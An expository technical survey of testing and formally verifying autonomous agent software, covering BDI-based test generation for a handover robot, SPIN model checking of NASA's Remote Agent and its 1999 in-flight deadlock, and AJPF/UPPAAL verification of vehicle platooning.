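*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compares BDI agents with a more established technique, which models the person and the robot as timed automata (state machines with clocks). The tester writes a property such as "the robot reaches this location within a minute", and a model checker finds a run in which it holds. The person's part of that run becomes a test. As a baseline, a third generator strings together random human actions.

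Each method produced 160 tests for the table robot. The table gives the number of tests that violated each requirement, out of those in which its monitor started:

| Requirement | Random | Timed automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| 2. Release it if the person is ready | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
| 3. Do not release it if the person is not ready | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
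| 4. Always release or discard a leg once activated | 0 of 57 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 72 |
| 5. Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |
| 6. Keep joint speed below 0.25 radians per second | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

The robot violated the first three requirements because it sometimes failed to decide within the time limit. It could also close its gripper while the person's hand was near. Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest making the program stop the gripper when a hand is close and no handover is taking place.

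They conclude that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations, because only those tests violated requirement 3. But only two tests did so, which is weak evidence. If BDI agents and automata were equally likely to expose this violation, both failures would come from BDI tests about one time in four. The automata also produced far more violations of requirements 1 and 2.

The gripper fault is the one most likely to injure somebody, and random tests were much better at finding it. Random generation produced 31 tests that violated requirement 5, compared with four from the BDI agents and two from the automata. This is probably because the modelled people follow the protocol and put their hands near the robot mainly when they should, while random sequences are not constrained by it. The group's first paper had recommended random sequences for checking that the program copes with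 people who depart from the protocol. Real people also do this, so safety tests need to include both people who follow the protocol and people who don't.

Tests generated from the models were clearly better than random tests at reaching the later stages of the task. The researchers sorted the possible sessions into 14 groups, according to how many legs the person requested and how the robot responded. The tests from BDI agents and from automata covered all 14 groups, while the random tests covered 11. No random test had the person ask for four legs without getting bored. The BDI tests also covered up to 92% of the robot's code, the highest coverage possible in this set-up.

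The BDI agents took 348 lines and about six hours to build, compared with 725 lines and about ten and a half hours for the automata. Each BDI test took five seconds to generate. The model checker took between a thousandth of a second and 33 seconds, but someone first had to write 91 properties in temporal logic. The hours come from one small project, but BDI agents also require less specialist knowledge, since a tester can choose "asks for two legs, then gets bored" without knowing temporal logic.

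The second case study in the same paper tests TIAGo, a mobile robot that fetches food, clears the table and checks the fridge and taps in a flat with a small dog. BDI agents, automata and random generation each produced 50 tests, and all three methods found violations of all four requirements. The program did not enforce the speed limit, and the robot fell over when it collided with the dog and could not finish its tasks. Automata found the most violations of every requirement, while BDI agents did about as well as random generation. The requests here are single commands that can come in any order, so a random generator has no long protocol to get through. This suggests that a BDI model is more worth building when the tests must follow a long protocol.

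### Knowing the right answer

To find faults, a tester needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the observed behaviour is correct. For a program that adds two numbers, the oracle can be a list of correct sums. But a cleaning agent may go left or right around a pillar, empty its bin now or later, and behave differently the next day, all without fault. Comparing its actions with one expected sequence would often report correct behaviour as a fault.

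Nguyen uses three kinds of oracle that set limits rather than prescribe a sequence. Constraints specify what the agent must never do. The interaction ontology identifies messages with impermissible contents. Stakeholders' requirements, such as those for safety or performance, provide measures like the distance to obstacles. All three let the agent choose among acceptable actions, but they also accept behaviour that breaks no rules but achieves nothing. A cleaning robot that never leaves its charging station would pass, so the tests must also measure cleaning.

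The assertion monitors for BERT2 take the same approach, and their results show why the exact wording of a requirement matters. Requirement 3 says that the robot must not release a leg if the person isn't ready. The researchers attribute the two violations of this requirement to the robot's failure to decide in time. A robot that is still holding the leg satisfies the requirement as written, so the monitor evidently also checked that the robot made a decision before the deadline. Someone who read only the requirement and the number of violations could conclude that the robot had twice released a leg too early.

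An independent oracle has to come from the requirements. For BERT2, the researchers took some of these from international safety standards for industrial and personal care robots. The agent that copies the robot's program could in principle serve as an oracle too, since it predicts what the robot will do, but its plans follow the structure of the real program. If the programmer misunderstood the task, the copy would probably contain the same misunderstanding, and its predictions would match the robot's incorrect behaviour.

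### From simulation to real machines

In simulation, a hand can be placed in the robot's gripper 31 times without injuring anyone. Testing is also fairly quick, since 160 tests of at most five minutes each take no more than about 13 hours. The simulation runs the real control program, so a fault such as the unguarded gripper is in the code itself. This is an advantage over checking a hand-built model of the program.

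Passing the tests is weaker evidence, because the people who built the simulation decided how often sensors fail, how a person moves and which head angles are worth sampling. A real worker might lean across the robot to reach a screwdriver, and the simulation may have no setting for that. The simulation can also show failures that wouldn't happen in reality. Whether a real TIAGo would fall over after bumping into a small dog depends on weights and friction that the simulator only approximates. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that testers can replace parts of a simulation with real hardware or real people, which narrows the gap between simulation and reality one component at a time. They also acknowledge that their tests are computed in advance, which doesn't suit robots that learn and adapt in a changing environment.

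Later researchers have applied both ideas to vehicles. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) continues the Bristol work with software agents that generate tests for simulated driverless cars. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) list several groups that use evolutionary search to test lane-keeping systems. They define a good scenario as one that makes the system violate a requirement, which is stricter than requiring only that the scenario be difficult.

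*Test Agents* (2018) proposes making each test case an agent that can reason, adapt and learn. The aim is to decentralise regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after changing a program. Boucherit, Castro and colleagues (2020) combine model checking with property-based testing, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks that a general property holds for each. They intend the method for safety-critical multi-agent systems, but their example is a simple automated distributing machine.

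Small examples like this are common. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz) reviewed 195 studies and found very limited evidence that the techniques work in industry. Many of the studies did not rigorously measure how effective or efficient their technique was, and the field lacked agreed benchmarks. Without such measurements and benchmarks, nobody can tell whether BDI agents would still outperform random tests on a program of 200,000 lines instead of 264.

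## Model checking a spacecraft's control software: Remote Agent

Testers usually cannot control the order in which concurrent programs take their steps. In May 1999, a fault that depended on this order blocked NASA's Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program that was controlling the Deep Space 1 probe. Two years earlier, researchers had used a model checker to find the same kind of fault in a different part of the program.

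Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands on board. The probe was then 122 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal took over 13 minutes to get there and back (Rayman, 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*).

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues) describes the program's three parts. The planner turns the goals into a schedule of tasks, using a model of the spacecraft. For example, the model specifies that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner adds a turn to the schedule. The executive carries out the schedule, breaking each task into commands and running several tasks at once. Livingstone, which diagnoses faults, compares the commands with sensor readings to infer which components have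 failed, and sends the executive suggested repairs. NASA treated Remote Agent as a single agent, but its parts run concurrently and wait for messages from one another, so it can fail in some of the same ways as a system of several agents.

### Tasks and locks in the executive

A task in the executive often needs some condition to hold, such as the camera being on, while another task may need the opposite. A task must therefore lock a condition in a shared lock table before bringing it about, much as a robot takes the token before entering the corridor.

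A locked condition can still fail, for example if a switch breaks. The executive keeps a database of the conditions that currently hold on the spacecraft, and a background program called the daemon compares this database with the lock table. If a condition that a task has locked and achieved no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on that condition.

The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes. Each change also adds one to a counter, so the daemon can detect changes that happen while it is busy. Before going back to sleep, it compares the counters with the values it last recorded, and it sleeps only if they match.

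### Translating the program for SPIN

In *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) describe how they applied the SPIN model checker to the executive. The executive was written in LISP, which SPIN cannot read. SPIN needs a model written in its own language, PROMELA, which describes concurrent processes that exchange messages or share variables (Holzmann, *Using SPIN*).

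The researchers wrote this model by hand in April and May 1997. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that about 3,000 lines of LISP became 500 lines of PROMELA. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and had only a few tasks and conditions, to limit the number of states. Building it took about 12 person-weeks over six weeks, and checking it took about another week.

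They checked two properties. The first is that a task releases all its locks before it ends. To check it, they put an assertion at the end of each task, a statement that must be true whenever the program reaches that point. The second is that if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it:

□ (condition_broken → ◇ tasks_informed)

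SPIN turns the negation of this formula into a small state machine that accepts exactly the runs in which a condition breaks and the tasks are never notified. It then explores the model and this machine together. If they have no run in common, the property holds in the model. Any run they share is a counterexample. SPIN also saves work through partial-order reduction. If two steps do not affect each other, such as two tasks changing their own private variables, it doesn't have to try both orders.

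The versions of the model typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN took between half a second and 20 seconds to explore them. Almost all the effort went into writing the model.

### What SPIN found

The analysis revealed five errors in the LISP code. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth merely made the program run some code twice. The first four appear only when tasks interleave their steps in an unexpected order. Remote Agent's programmers said that other methods would probably not have found these errors.

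The first property failed because of an error in how tasks released their locks. The programmers had made sure that a task would still release its locks if the daemon interrupted it, but they hadn't protected the release itself from interruption. If the daemon interrupted a task while it was releasing a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in the table. Another task that needed the opposite condition could then be waiting for a task that no longer existed.

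Another error was in the daemon, which goes to sleep if it finds nothing wrong and the counters show no new changes. If a condition breaks and a counter goes up after the daemon compares the counters but before it goes to sleep, it sleeps anyway and misses the change. The two robots in the corridor also collided because looking and acting were separate steps. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the start of the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

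### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The team had made the camera appear to be stuck on. The planner made a new schedule that allowed for this, and Remote Agent went on to photograph asteroids and start the ion engine. Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The executive was blocked, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy. Rayman recorded that the engine later stopped because of a back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when starting it.

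*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that by late Tuesday afternoon the team had traced the problem to a race condition between two tasks in the executive. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two concurrent steps happens first. Here the wrong order led to a deadlock, in which each task waits for something that only the other can provide.

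The simplified example below shows how this happens. Task A follows the code that Havelund and colleagues published, and task B is a minimal partner for it.

```
Task A, repeatedly:
   if seen_A = count_1 then sleep until signal 1
   seen_A := count_1
   send signal 2

Task B, repeatedly:
   send signal 1
   if seen_B = count_2 then sleep until signal 2
   seen_B := count_2
```

Sending a signal adds one to its counter and wakes any task that is already asleep waiting for it. All the counters start at zero.

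| Step | Event | count_1 | count_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A compares seen_A with count_1 and finds both are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B sends signal 1, but A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B compares seen_B with count_2 and finds both are 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B goes to sleep until signal 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | A goes to sleep until signal 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only B can send signal 1 and only A can send signal 2, so both tasks sleep forever. If B sends signal 1 before A's comparison, the comparison detects that the counter has changed and A doesn't go to sleep. If B sends it after A has fallen asleep, the signal wakes A. Putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section in both tasks allows only these two harmless orders.

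The same mistake was less dangerous in the daemon, because any later change to the table or the database would wake it. The two tasks in flight depended on each other for signals, so neither could recover.

### Flying with a known fault

Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives before it blocked. The team quickly wrote a fix, but the mission's managers did not send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They approved a new six-hour run for Friday with the fault still in the program. They considered another deadlock very unlikely because the fault had not appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The deadlock did not recur on Friday, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

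The ground record was weaker evidence than it seems. The fault had appeared in less than a day in space, after thousands of opportunities on the ground. This may have been bad luck, but the timing on the spacecraft may also have differed from that on the ground, which would make the ground tests a poor guide to the risk. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order of steps depends heavily on the operating system and the other tasks running. The decision to fly was still defensible, since the team had prepared for another deadlock and could switch Remote Agent off with a single command.

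### Why the tests missed it

The team had tested Remote Agent extensively, on platforms that resembled the spacecraft to different degrees. Bernard and colleagues give these figures for the formal tests:

| Platform | Equipment | Speed compared with real time | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX | Workstations with simple simulators | 35 times | 269 for the planner, repeated for six releases |
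| Babybed | Ordinary processors with simple simulators | 7 times | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor with the mission's simulators | Same | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Flight processor and spare flight hardware | Same | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight processor and spare flight hardware | Same | 2 |

Testing found many faults, but the reported counts differ. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 bugs in six months, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months.

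The team ran the fewest tests on the most realistic platforms, because those platforms ran in real time and other teams needed them too. But more tests of the same kind might not have exposed the deadlock, because it required very precise timing. As with the two robots in the corridor, many runs in a row can miss that timing by chance.

The team had also focused its tests on the models of the spacecraft rather than the general-purpose engines that use them. Bernard and colleagues consider this reasonable for code that has worked unchanged for years, but not for newer code. They recommend formal methods for the engines, especially the executive, because the work of checking an engine that stays the same could serve several missions.

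Testing worked better for the planner, whose results depend mainly on its inputs. The first tests covered every pair of input values but missed a problem that depended on three: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation pictures were due and how long a turn took. For the final two-day scenario, the team identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change if the planner had to start again. It derived 88 tests from these moments, instead of testing all 172,800 possible starting times, and found two more bugs. Choosing such tests requires knowing which moments matter, and nobody had anticipated the timing that blocked the executive.

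### Finding the fault in a weekend

After the deadlock, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center that included the SPIN researchers set out to find the fault independently. They had the source code and knew the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes. On Friday, some of them began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The next day they gave these lines to the others without saying where they thought the error was.

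By Sunday morning, the second group had built a small model in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated it into PROMELA, and SPIN found the deadlock that had happened in flight. The researchers had developed Java PathFinder after 1997 to avoid translating programs by hand, but it didn't accept LISP, so they still had to write the Java model themselves. Later tools avoid this step by checking the running program itself.

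The weekend experiment is weaker evidence for model checking than the 1997 work, because SPIN did not search the whole executive. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from the earlier error and narrowed the search to a small piece of code. SPIN then confirmed their suspicion by producing a run that ended in deadlock. Because so little code was involved, simplifying it took only about two hours.

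### Differences between the model and the program

SPIN's search is exhaustive only for the model. In 1997 the researchers made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that the simplified model would keep the code's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, but this does not show how many other errors the simplifications removed.

Simplification can also introduce errors. In the Java model, each counter runs from 0 to 2 and then returns to 0, because a counter that grows forever would create too many states. If three signals arrived between two comparisons, the model's counter would look unchanged, though the real one would have risen by three. The two tasks in the example take turns, so this can't happen there, but in another system it could produce a deadlock that the real program doesn't have.

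The group therefore built a tool that replaces the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "this task's count equals the event's count". When the tool cannot determine whether a statement is true after a step, the model allows both possibilities. The model therefore over-approximates the program's behavior, so any safety property proved for the model also holds for the program. The user still has to choose the statements, and a poor choice gives a model too rough to prove anything.

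None of this would have helped with code outside the model. Havelund and colleagues say they had not checked the part that failed because their aim in 1997 was to evaluate the technique, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. To cover it, they would have had to update the model as the program changed, which is a lot of work when the first version takes 12 person-weeks. Someone could instead have searched the new code for the pattern that SPIN had already exposed, which would have taken much less work.

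Friday's run produced another problem that the 1997 model did not cover. A message about the engine got lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real state. The developers knew that lost messages could cause this, but had decided that protecting against them was beyond the experiment's scope. The mismatch turned out to be harmless.

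## Model checking the agent program itself: a platoon of vehicles

The SPIN results for Remote Agent apply to a model that researchers wrote by hand. In program model checking, the tool instead executes the program that will control the machine. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to a platoon, a column in which each vehicle automatically follows the one in front.

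A professional driver steers the lead vehicle. Its onboard agent, the leader, decides which vehicles may join or leave the platoon. Each follower has its own agent, which exchanges messages with the leader and decides when to switch the automatic speed and steering controls on or off.

### Joining and leaving

Suppose a car wants to join in front of vehicle X, which is already in the platoon. The procedure is as follows:

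1. The car's agent sends the leader a request that states the position it wants.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to make room.
3. X drops back until the gap is about 17 metres and reports this. The leader then sends the car its agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the car closes up on the vehicle ahead.
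6. When the distance is less than 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close up. Once the spacing is back to about 5 metres, the leader confirms that the car has joined.

Joining at the rear is simpler because no other vehicle has to make room. The 20-metre condition probably matters most there, since a car that has moved into a 17-metre gap is already close enough to the vehicle ahead.

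Kamali and colleagues drew safety requirements for the agents from these procedures. A car may change lane only after the leader has agreed. It must be in the correct lane, behind the vehicle it will follow, before automatic control takes over. Automatic steering may start only when the car is close enough to that vehicle. A follower may not leave without the leader's permission, except in an emergency. When it leaves, it must keep automatic control on until it has dropped back to the maximum spacing.

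### A decision-maker separate from the controllers

The software in each vehicle has three layers. Feedback controllers, which Kamali and colleagues wrote in MATLAB, continuously adjust speed and steering. A BDI agent makes the decisions. Between them, an "abstraction agent" turns measurements into beliefs and the BDI agent's instructions into settings for the controllers. For example, if the distance to the vehicle ahead falls from 20.3 to 19.8 metres, the abstraction agent can add the belief that it is close enough, and the BDI agent receives only that belief.

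The alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single mathematical model of both decisions and continuous motion. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that such automata scale badly when the decisions are complex, and that a model checker must often treat the whole system as one unit. With separate layers, the model checker can examine the decisions on their own.

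Kamali and colleagues wrote the decision-making agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. This is the plan that starts the lane change, with some repeated punctuation left out:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+!joining(X, Y) [achieve]` | The agent has the goal of joining. X is the car and Y marks its place in the platoon. "Achieve" means that the agent keeps trying plans until it believes it has joined. |
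| `B name(X)` | Use this plan only if the agent believes that it is X, |
| `B join_agreement(X, Y)` | believes that the leader has agreed, |
| `~B changed_lane` | does not believe that it has changed lane, |
| `~G set_spacing(Z) [achieve]` | and does not have the goal of adjusting its spacing. |
| `<- +!speed_contr(0) [perform]` | Then switch speed control to manual, |
| `+!steering_contr(0) [perform]` | switch steering to manual, |
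| `perf(changing_lane(1))` | start the lane change, |
| `*changed_lane` | and wait until the belief that the car has changed lane arrives. |

The rows from `B name(X)` to `~G set_spacing(Z)` are the plan's guard, the conditions under which the agent may use it. `~B` means only that the agent lacks a belief. If the sensors fail to report a completed lane change, the agent keeps waiting at the last line and doesn't conclude that the car is still in the old lane.

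Further plans cover the other steps. A reasoning rule lets the agent conclude that it has joined the platoon when it believes that the car is in the right lane, that both controllers are on and that the leader has confirmed.

### Running the program on every combination of beliefs

The agent's behaviour depends on which messages and sensor reports arrive, and when. If four beliefs can each arrive or fail to arrive in each reasoning cycle, there are 16 possible inputs per cycle and 4,096 possible sequences over three cycles. AJPF checks all of them, without assuming that any is more likely than another.

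AJPF can do this because the interpreter that runs Gwendolen programs is itself a Java program. Java PathFinder originally translated programs for SPIN but now has its own Java virtual machine, which can save the complete state of a running program, return to it later and continue differently. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues) explains how AJPF adds the agent level. Like SPIN, AJPF turns the negated property into a small state machine, which it updates after every reasoning cycle. If the state machine shows a violation, AJPF reports the steps that led to it. If the run reaches a state already explored, AJPF goes back to the last point with an untried input. In a system with several agents, it also explores different choices of which agent runs next, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes.

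AJPF saves a lot of work by storing states only at the end of a reasoning cycle. On a small example from Bordini and colleagues, it visited 11 states in four seconds, while plain Java PathFinder visited 11,080 in seven minutes. But storing states this way means AJPF can miss a violation that appears and disappears within one cycle.

Properties for AJPF combine temporal operators with operators for the agent's state. The requirement that a car waits for the leader's agreement becomes, with shorter names than in the original,

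□ (G joining ∧ ¬B agreement) → □ ¬D change_lane

B again stands for belief, G for a goal of the car's agent, and D for an action it performs. The formula means that if the agent always has the goal of joining and never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts a lane change.

Checking this formula catches premature lane changes as long as the simulation allows runs in which the agreement never arrives. A run in which a car changes lane immediately and receives the agreement ten seconds later does not violate the formula, because the agreement does arrive. However, the program's first steps cannot depend on a later message, so AJPF also explores a run that starts the same way but in which the agreement never arrives, and that run violates the formula.

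The plan's guard requires the agreement, but that alone doesn't establish the property, because the guard restricts only that plan and the procedure for leaving also includes a lane change. AJPF's result covers all the plans, in any order in which messages can trigger them. For a program this short, a careful programmer could probably reach the same conclusion by checking every place where the lane-change action occurs, but that becomes much harder as plans are added.

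Kamali and colleagues ran this check on a single follower and replaced the other vehicles, the communication and the car itself with simple automata. The check took about 12 hours. They estimate that AJPF is at least ten times slower than Java PathFinder, which is already slow, so checking a whole platoon with it was not feasible. AJPF also could not measure time.

### The whole platoon in UPPAAL

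Kamali and colleagues used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to check the platoon as a whole. Timed automata are state machines with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock, or be allowed only when a clock's value is within a certain range. To model a lane change of 15 to 25 seconds, the automaton resets a clock on entering a state called "changing". It may leave this state once the clock reaches 15, and must leave by 25. A clock has infinitely many possible values, so UPPAAL groups values that allow the same behaviour and checks each group once.

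The model contains a leader and three followers. Each follower has one automaton for the vehicle and one for its agent. The agent automaton includes the agent's messages and commands but not its beliefs or plans. A lane change can fail to finish in time, but adjusting the spacing always succeeds. The leader handles one request at a time.

These are the main properties they report:

| Property | Tool |
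|---|---|
| A car that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lane and never switches on automatic speed control | AJPF |
| A car that asks to join and eventually receives the agreement eventually starts to change lane, if it is not already in the right one | AJPF |
| A car that never believes it has changed lane never switches on automatic speed control | AJPF |
| A car that never believes it is close enough never switches on automatic steering | AJPF |
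| A follower that never believes it has permission to leave never switches off automatic control | AJPF |
| When a car has the leader's agreement, the vehicle that had to make room has done so | UPPAAL |
| A request to join leads to a larger gap, and the gap closes again afterwards | UPPAAL |
| Joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and leaving takes 30 to 50 | UPPAAL |

UPPAAL needed less than three seconds for its properties. Kamali and colleagues report no errors in the agent program.

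A departing follower must keep automatic control on until it has dropped back, but the property about leaving covers only the leader's permission. Kamali and colleagues explain that the leader gives permission only after the follower has reported the larger gap. In their description of the procedure, however, the follower drops back after receiving permission. With that order, a follower could switch off automatic control while only five metres behind the next vehicle and still satisfy the property.

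The time limits don't match the stated durations either. According to the paper, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, and opening a gap, closing up and restoring the spacing take 5 to 15 seconds each. Joining would then take 30 to 70 seconds, so a lower limit of 50 could not hold. Durations of 20 to 30 seconds for the lane change and 10 to 20 for each of the others would give exactly 50 to 90 for joining, and also the reported 30 to 50 for leaving. The model probably used those durations, and UPPAAL can prove a time limit only for the durations entered in the model.

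### Why two partial checks can be enough

AJPF examined the real agent program in simplified surroundings, and UPPAAL examined simplified agents in surroundings with clocks. A theorem by Kamali and colleagues states when the two results together hold for the complete system. For two vehicles, that system is

V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂

V stands for a vehicle with its controllers and environment, A for an agent program and Comms for the communication between them. The sign ∥ means that the parts run concurrently. Let φₐ be the agent properties and φₜ the timing properties, and let a prime mark a simplified part. The theorem requires three checks:

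- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms′ satisfies φₐ
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms′ satisfies φₐ
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies φₜ

If all three succeed, the complete system satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

The argument for the agent properties relies on over-approximation. V′ and Comms′ have no clocks, so "a message arrives within three seconds" becomes "a message arrives eventually". The untimed model still allows every run that meets the time limit, along with many slower ones, so a property proved for all its runs also holds in the timed system. Adding the other vehicle doesn't change this result, because φₐ refers only to one agent's own beliefs, goals and actions.

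For the timing properties, A′ must send the same messages and commands as the real agent program at the same times. Replacing A with A′ then does not affect any clock.

This reasoning depends on several conditions. No property may refer to what one agent believes about another agent's beliefs. The agent program must contain no time limits of its own, and its calculations must be fast enough that the time they take can be ignored. A formula also may not place a time limit on a belief. "The car joins within 90 seconds, and its agent believes that the leader has agreed" is acceptable because a different tool can check each half. Neither tool can check "If messages from the leader stop, the agent believes within half a second that it has lost contact", because AJPF has no clocks and the UPPAAL model does not represent beliefs. A real platoon would need such requirements for emergencies.

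The simplified surroundings must also allow everything that can really happen. Kamali and colleagues did not have detailed implementations of the communication and the vehicles, so V and Comms are models too. Over-approximating a model does not protect against something the model left out. For example, if every message in Comms arrives within three seconds, every message in Comms′ still arrives eventually, so neither model includes lost messages.

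Kamali and colleagues wrote the UPPAAL model by hand, so the condition on A′ brings back the problem that program model checking was supposed to remove. To connect the model to the program, they described the model's behaviour, apart from its timing, in temporal formulas and used AJPF to check that the agent program satisfied them. This is better evidence than the informal comparison for Remote Agent, but it covers only the behaviour that the formulas describe. Kamali and colleagues suggested that AJPF could generate the automata from the program.

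### Correct decisions, given the agent's beliefs

Like the formula for the rescue robot, the agent properties concern choices rather than outcomes. Dennis and colleagues describe this as replacing □ ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with □ B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening). The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

Dennis and colleagues give two main reasons for accepting this weaker guarantee. First, a model of the real world contains many assumptions that are hard to find afterwards, whereas a proof about the agent's decisions makes clear that it does not establish whether the agent's beliefs are true. Second, in many of these systems the agent replaces a human driver or pilot, while engineers already trust the controllers. A certifying authority therefore mainly wants to know whether the agent would decide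 as a competent person would, given the same information.

That suits the rules for joining and leaving, but it leaves out much of the danger in a platoon. At 90 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers five metres in 0.2 seconds. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the controllers have to prevent a collision, and the proofs assume that they will. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (Rashid, Siddique and Hasan, 2018) addresses the control layer separately.

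A belief can also be true when an agent forms it and become dangerous later, as in the corridor with two robots. The leader waits only as long as joining should take, and if it has heard nothing by then, it tells X to close the gap. A slow driver might be moving into the gap at that moment, while the vehicle's agent still believes the leader has agreed. None of the listed properties rules this out.

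The most serious gap is that the verified program lacks two procedures a platoon needs, one for staying safe when messages are delayed and another for breaking up when the delays don't end. Kamali and colleagues left both out because AJPF could not verify any property once they were included. The verified code did control vehicles in a driving simulator, and the researchers were developing a real vehicle to run it, but it is not ready for a motorway without these emergency procedures.

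The platoon also has a fixed leader. In *Formal verification of the on-the-fly vehicle platooning protocol*, Mallozzi and Sciancalepore use timed automata to check a protocol in which the vehicles negotiate who leads.

### Adding space

In the original system, a driver changed lane, and the proofs assumed that the lane change was safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller that decides whether there is room.

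Each vehicle has a reservation, the stretch of road that it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. Before changing lane, it makes a claim on a stretch of the new lane, much like switching on an indicator. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits. If the overlap persists, it withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent. Otherwise the claim becomes a reservation, and the vehicle holds space in both lanes until it has moved over. The safety property for a vehicle e is

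□ ¬∃c (c ≠ e ∧ ⟨re(e) ∧ re(c)⟩)

Here re(e) is the reservation of e, ∃c means "there is a vehicle c", and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road". No other vehicle's reservation ever overlaps e's.

To prove this, Kamali, Linker and Fisher showed that their controller is a special case of a more general one already proved safe in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They used UPPAAL to check a leader and four vehicles, and found that the system cannot deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the old time limits still hold.

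They did not run AJPF again, reasoning that the new controller exchanges the same kinds of message with the agent as the old one. This saved a lot of time. However, they describe the agent program as unchanged in one place and as having minor changes in another. Even a minor change matters, because the purpose of checking the program itself is to prove properties of the exact code that runs.

The safety proof also assumes that every vehicle, including those outside the platoon, keeps its distance and follows the rules for claims, an assumption that fails if a motorist cuts into the gap.

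### Adding probabilities

AJPF treats a sensor fault that happens once in a million journeys like one that happens every day. This is suitable for proving that something never happens, but not for estimating how often it does. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes a simpler kind of BDI agent for estimating such frequencies. A tool can translate the agent's program into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The programmer adds the probabilities that each action succeeds and that each sensor report arrives.

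Izzo and colleagues use the example of an unmanned boat that searches an area for mines. One version of the model has 270,268 states. PRISM took 38 seconds to build it and two seconds to calculate that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.64. After building the model, PRISM can check further properties quickly. They suggest that the boat could use PRISM during a mission to choose the plan most likely to succeed.

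The answer of 0.64 is only as reliable as the programmer's estimates. In rough seas, the boat waits for instructions, and the model assumes that the operators tell it to continue with probability 0.6 and to abort with probability 0.4.

### Making the check faster

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to verify a property that SPIN verified in 65 seconds. Much of the later work therefore uses the agent program to generate a model and leaves the checking to a faster tool. Yang and Holvoet do this for vGOAL, their language for specifying agents' decisions. The software that makes the agents' decisions during operation also generates the model, and a proof shows that the software and the model behave the same way.

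They tested the method on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces and request access to locations to avoid collisions. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and the whole process took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours. About 95% of that time went into generating the model, so a faster model checker would have saved little time.

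Yang and Holvoet therefore also offer a quicker search for errors. It checks each robot alone with all its deliveries, and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in every combination. For the largest case, these 11 smaller checks took 25 minutes. An error in any of them means the full specification is faulty. Even if all 11 succeed, the full system could still fail, for example when one robot starts its third delivery while another is still on its first.

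## Any number of agents: verifying robot swarms

The checks on the platoon and the warehouse robots fixed the number of agents in advance. A proof for five robots does not by itself cover six. In a building with five charging points, for example, five delivery robots never have to wait to charge, but six might.

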